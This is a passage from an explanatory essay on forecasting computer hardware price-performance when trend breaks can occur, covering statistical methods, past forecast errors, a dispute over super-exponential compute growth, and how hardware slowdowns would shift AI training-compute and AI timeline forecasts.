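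1. Divide the record at its breaks, and assume that the trend rates of all the periods come from one shared distribution.
2. Estimate the average and spread of that distribution from the periods observed so far. Periods with similar rates imply that the next rate will be similar too.
3. Estimate the yearly chance of a break from how long past periods lasted, combined with a prior assumption.
4. Simulate the future. Until a new break arrives, a path keeps the current rate, and at each break it takes a new one from the shared distribution.
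5. Repeat for different numbers of past breaks, and weight the results by how well each number fits the record.

They tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. Monthly data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks, and they then used the method to forecast the next 60 months. Its root-mean-square error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record and 2.00 for a five-year rolling window. The test is encouraging but narrow, because all the forecasts started from December 1997 and there was probably a break around the end of 2000, which favours a method that allows for future breaks.

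A yearly hardware series has far fewer data points than 50 years of monthly interest rates, so the prior assumptions would affect the results more. Even the interest-rate results depended on how much variation between periods Pesaran and colleagues assumed. When they assumed too little, the estimates for different periods bunched together. Hardware analysts could pool periods from several products, but they should count a shared shortage or inflation surge as one event, not as a separate break in each product.

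The shared distribution also reduces the uncertainty in long forecasts. In the simple model, the changes from successive breaks add up, so the trend rate can drift without limit. If each new rate instead comes from a distribution around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and today's rate equals that average, the added variance is 0.82 at ten years and 5.2 at twenty. The corresponding figures in the simple model are 1.04 and 8.3.

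### Do past forecasts show this much error?

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are evidence against the illustrative values. With estimates from five yearly changes, ordinary forecast error has a variance of 10K² five years ahead and 100K² twenty years ahead. The illustrative breaks would add 2.3K² and 145K², so squared errors should average about 1.2 times the formula's value at five years and 2.4 times at twenty.

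The real errors stayed at about twice the value given by the formula for independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond point out that it is easy to construct plausible processes in which a varying trend rate makes squared errors grow faster than τ², as they do in the simple model, but they found no strong support for such growth.

So breaks in the average technology's trend are probably rarer or smaller, relative to its volatility, than the example assumes. Hardware could be different, and the hindcasts probably understate breaks because of how Farmer and Lafond selected the technologies.

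Adding an allowance for breaks to the wider interval risks counting them twice, because that interval, with a carry-over θ of 0.63, matches errors that already include the effect of past breaks. For transistors it implies a variance of 0.56 at five years, 1.32 at ten and 3.3 at twenty. Independent shocks plus the illustrative breaks give 0.46, 1.77 and 10.1. Up to about seven years, the wider interval already covers the example, and a forecaster should add nothing to it. At twenty years the two variances differ by a factor of three, and no hardware record is long enough to show which is closer, so a forecaster should report both.

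### Gradual changes and limits

The trend rate might drift a little every year instead of jumping. If the yearly drift is random with standard deviation q, it adds a variance of about q²τ³/3, which is the formula for breaks with q² in place of λs². With q = 0.056, drift adds as much variance as the illustrative breaks. But drift moves every path slightly off the old trend, while those breaks leave 78% of five-year paths on it and may move the rest a long way off. Simulating breaks is therefore better for buyers who mainly fear a large, sudden shortfall.

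Progress might also approach a limit. Forecasters often use a *logistic curve*, on which price-performance P grows at a rate of

g × (1 − P/L)

where g is the original growth rate and L is the limit. At a tenth of the limit, growth is still 90% of its original rate, a slowdown too small to find in noisy prices. If price-performance originally doubled every 2.5 years, growth falls to half its original rate only eight years later. Past prices therefore say almost nothing about where the limit is until it is close. The estimate has to come from physics and engineering, as it could have for clock speeds.

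A third possibility is that the percentage rate of improvement keeps rising. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over very long periods, and suggest that a steady exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

### Tenfold or a thousandfold by 2030

A dispute in 2023 shows how much the choice of curve matters. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that runs from mechanical calculators in 1900 to modern chips. The post argued that recent estimates, with doubling times of two to three years, covered only the GPU era. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and a new technology has always taken over. On the long curve, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and getting shorter. Extending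 an ordinary exponential to 2030 gave roughly a 10-fold gain in price-performance, compared with closer to 1,000-fold for the long curve.

The author admitted in the comments to fitting the curve by eye and treated 1,000-fold as approximate, but did not expect less than 100-fold. Commenters asked what theory justified such a curve and pointed to physical limits on the size and energy use of transistors. A former chip designer offered more direct evidence from a published list of record prices. By his reading, performance per dollar had improved 100-fold in the six years to 2003, again in the nine years to 2012, and again in the next eleven. On these figures, the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years, whereas the long curve requires it to shorten.

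The author replied that prices could fall even if chips improved slowly, because demand for AI would make chip production cheaper. Another commenter noted reports that Nvidia's margins were 80% to 90% of its selling price. Removing such a margin would cause a one-time drop in chip prices of five to ten times.

Data since then strongly favour the ordinary exponential. In Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, which matches a steady path to 10-fold in seven years. The other curve implies a gain of at least 7.8-fold over the same period, which is what a constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give. To reach 1,000-fold by early 2030, price-performance would now have to double about every six months.

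Epoch AI's figure is an average, whereas Kurzweil's chart shows record-holders, and the near-perfect match with the 10-fold path is partly luck. But a longer comparison supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, a doubling every 1.7 years over about nine years. Epoch AI measured the same doubling time for 2023 to 2025, so there is no sign of acceleration. If growth of 49% a year continued until early 2030, the total gain since early 2023 would be about 16-fold, with a range of 9-fold to 35-fold based on Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate.

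A new kind of hardware could still appear before 2030. A forecaster can give that a small probability as a separate scenario, which is more honest than building it into the central curve.

### What a hardware break does to AI training

The amount of computing that goes into training an AI model is

training compute = spending × computing per dollar

so the yearly growth factors multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth at 5-fold a year for the training compute of leading language models, 3.5-fold for training costs and 1.49-fold for the performance per dollar of chips. The last two multiply to 5.2, close to the measured 5, although the figures cover different periods. In logs, hardware accounts for 0.40 of a total of 1.65, or about a quarter of the growth. Spending accounts for the rest.

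Another analysis by Epoch AI splits the growth differently, into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Faster chips again contribute about a quarter, but this measures speed per chip rather than per dollar. A break in prices would mostly change the number of chips companies can afford.

If the hardware trend rate halved, performance per dollar would grow 22% a year instead of 49%. After five years a given budget would buy 2.7 times less computing than forecast. How long a delay that causes depends on spending:

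| | Spending grows 3.5-fold a year | Spending grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware's share of growth | 24% | 93% |
| Yearly growth in compute, current hardware trend | 5.2-fold | 1.53-fold |
| Yearly growth in compute, trend rate halved | 4.3-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Years to 100-fold compute, current hardware trend | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Years to 100-fold compute, trend rate halved | 3.2 | 20.1 |

A hardware break delays AI developers by a few months while spending grows this fast, but by most of a decade once spending can grow only as fast as the economy. That slowdown in spending may be near. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year, and three more years of 4-fold growth would take that to $2.6 trillion a year.

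The calculation assumes that spending doesn't depend on hardware prices, but it does. After a slowdown, companies might spend more to reach the same amount of computing, or they might decide that larger models are no longer worth the cost.

### Hardware prices in published AI forecasts

For decades, researchers have based AI forecasts on the price of computing. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated when computers would match the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

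Ajeya Cotra made the method much more detailed in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. Cotra thought this forecast was probably the least informed part of the model.

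Her supporting argument partly allows for a break. She lists the sources of a 144-fold gain over about 20 years: 3-fold from better transistors, 6-fold from chips designed for AI, and three further 2-fold gains from lower prices. Two of those last three depend on progress slowing down, because manufacturers can spread the cost of research and equipment over more chips if designs change less often. A slowdown would therefore bring some savings, but each only once.

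Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up its own development, were fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Their large error was in *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in how efficiently software uses computing. They put it at 30% a year, but it was about 200%. When John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

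The post also quotes an earlier criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single fixed halving time for computing prices. He wanted a distribution that could change over time, which a model of future breaks provides. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which put tournament forecasters' answers into Cotra's model, concluded that the halving time of prices and the doubling time of spending could significantly change the model's forecast dates for people who accept the rest of the model.

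A 2023 model by Epoch AI partly allows for future breaks. It runs many simulations, each with its own rate of improvement from specialised chip designs, and caps the total gain from specialisation at 250-fold. But each simulation keeps its rate until the cap, so none contains a sudden break. Like Cotra's argument, the model includes an offset to slower progress, because it assumes that owners keep a GPU for 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in speed. At 30% growth that is three years, and if progress stopped it would be twelve, so each chip would do four times as much work over its life for the same purchase price.

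Adding breaks to such a model takes only a few lines of code. In each simulated year, the hardware trend rate changes with probability λ, by a random amount with standard deviation s. If λ is 0.05, s is 0.2 (half the current trend rate for AI chips) and spending keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, breaks typically shift the date when compute reaches a given level by about two months when that date is five years away, and by six months when it is ten years away. For forecasts of the next few years, leaving out hardware breaks is a much smaller error than Cotra's error about algorithms. If spending grows only 3% a year, the typical shift at ten years rises to nearly two years.
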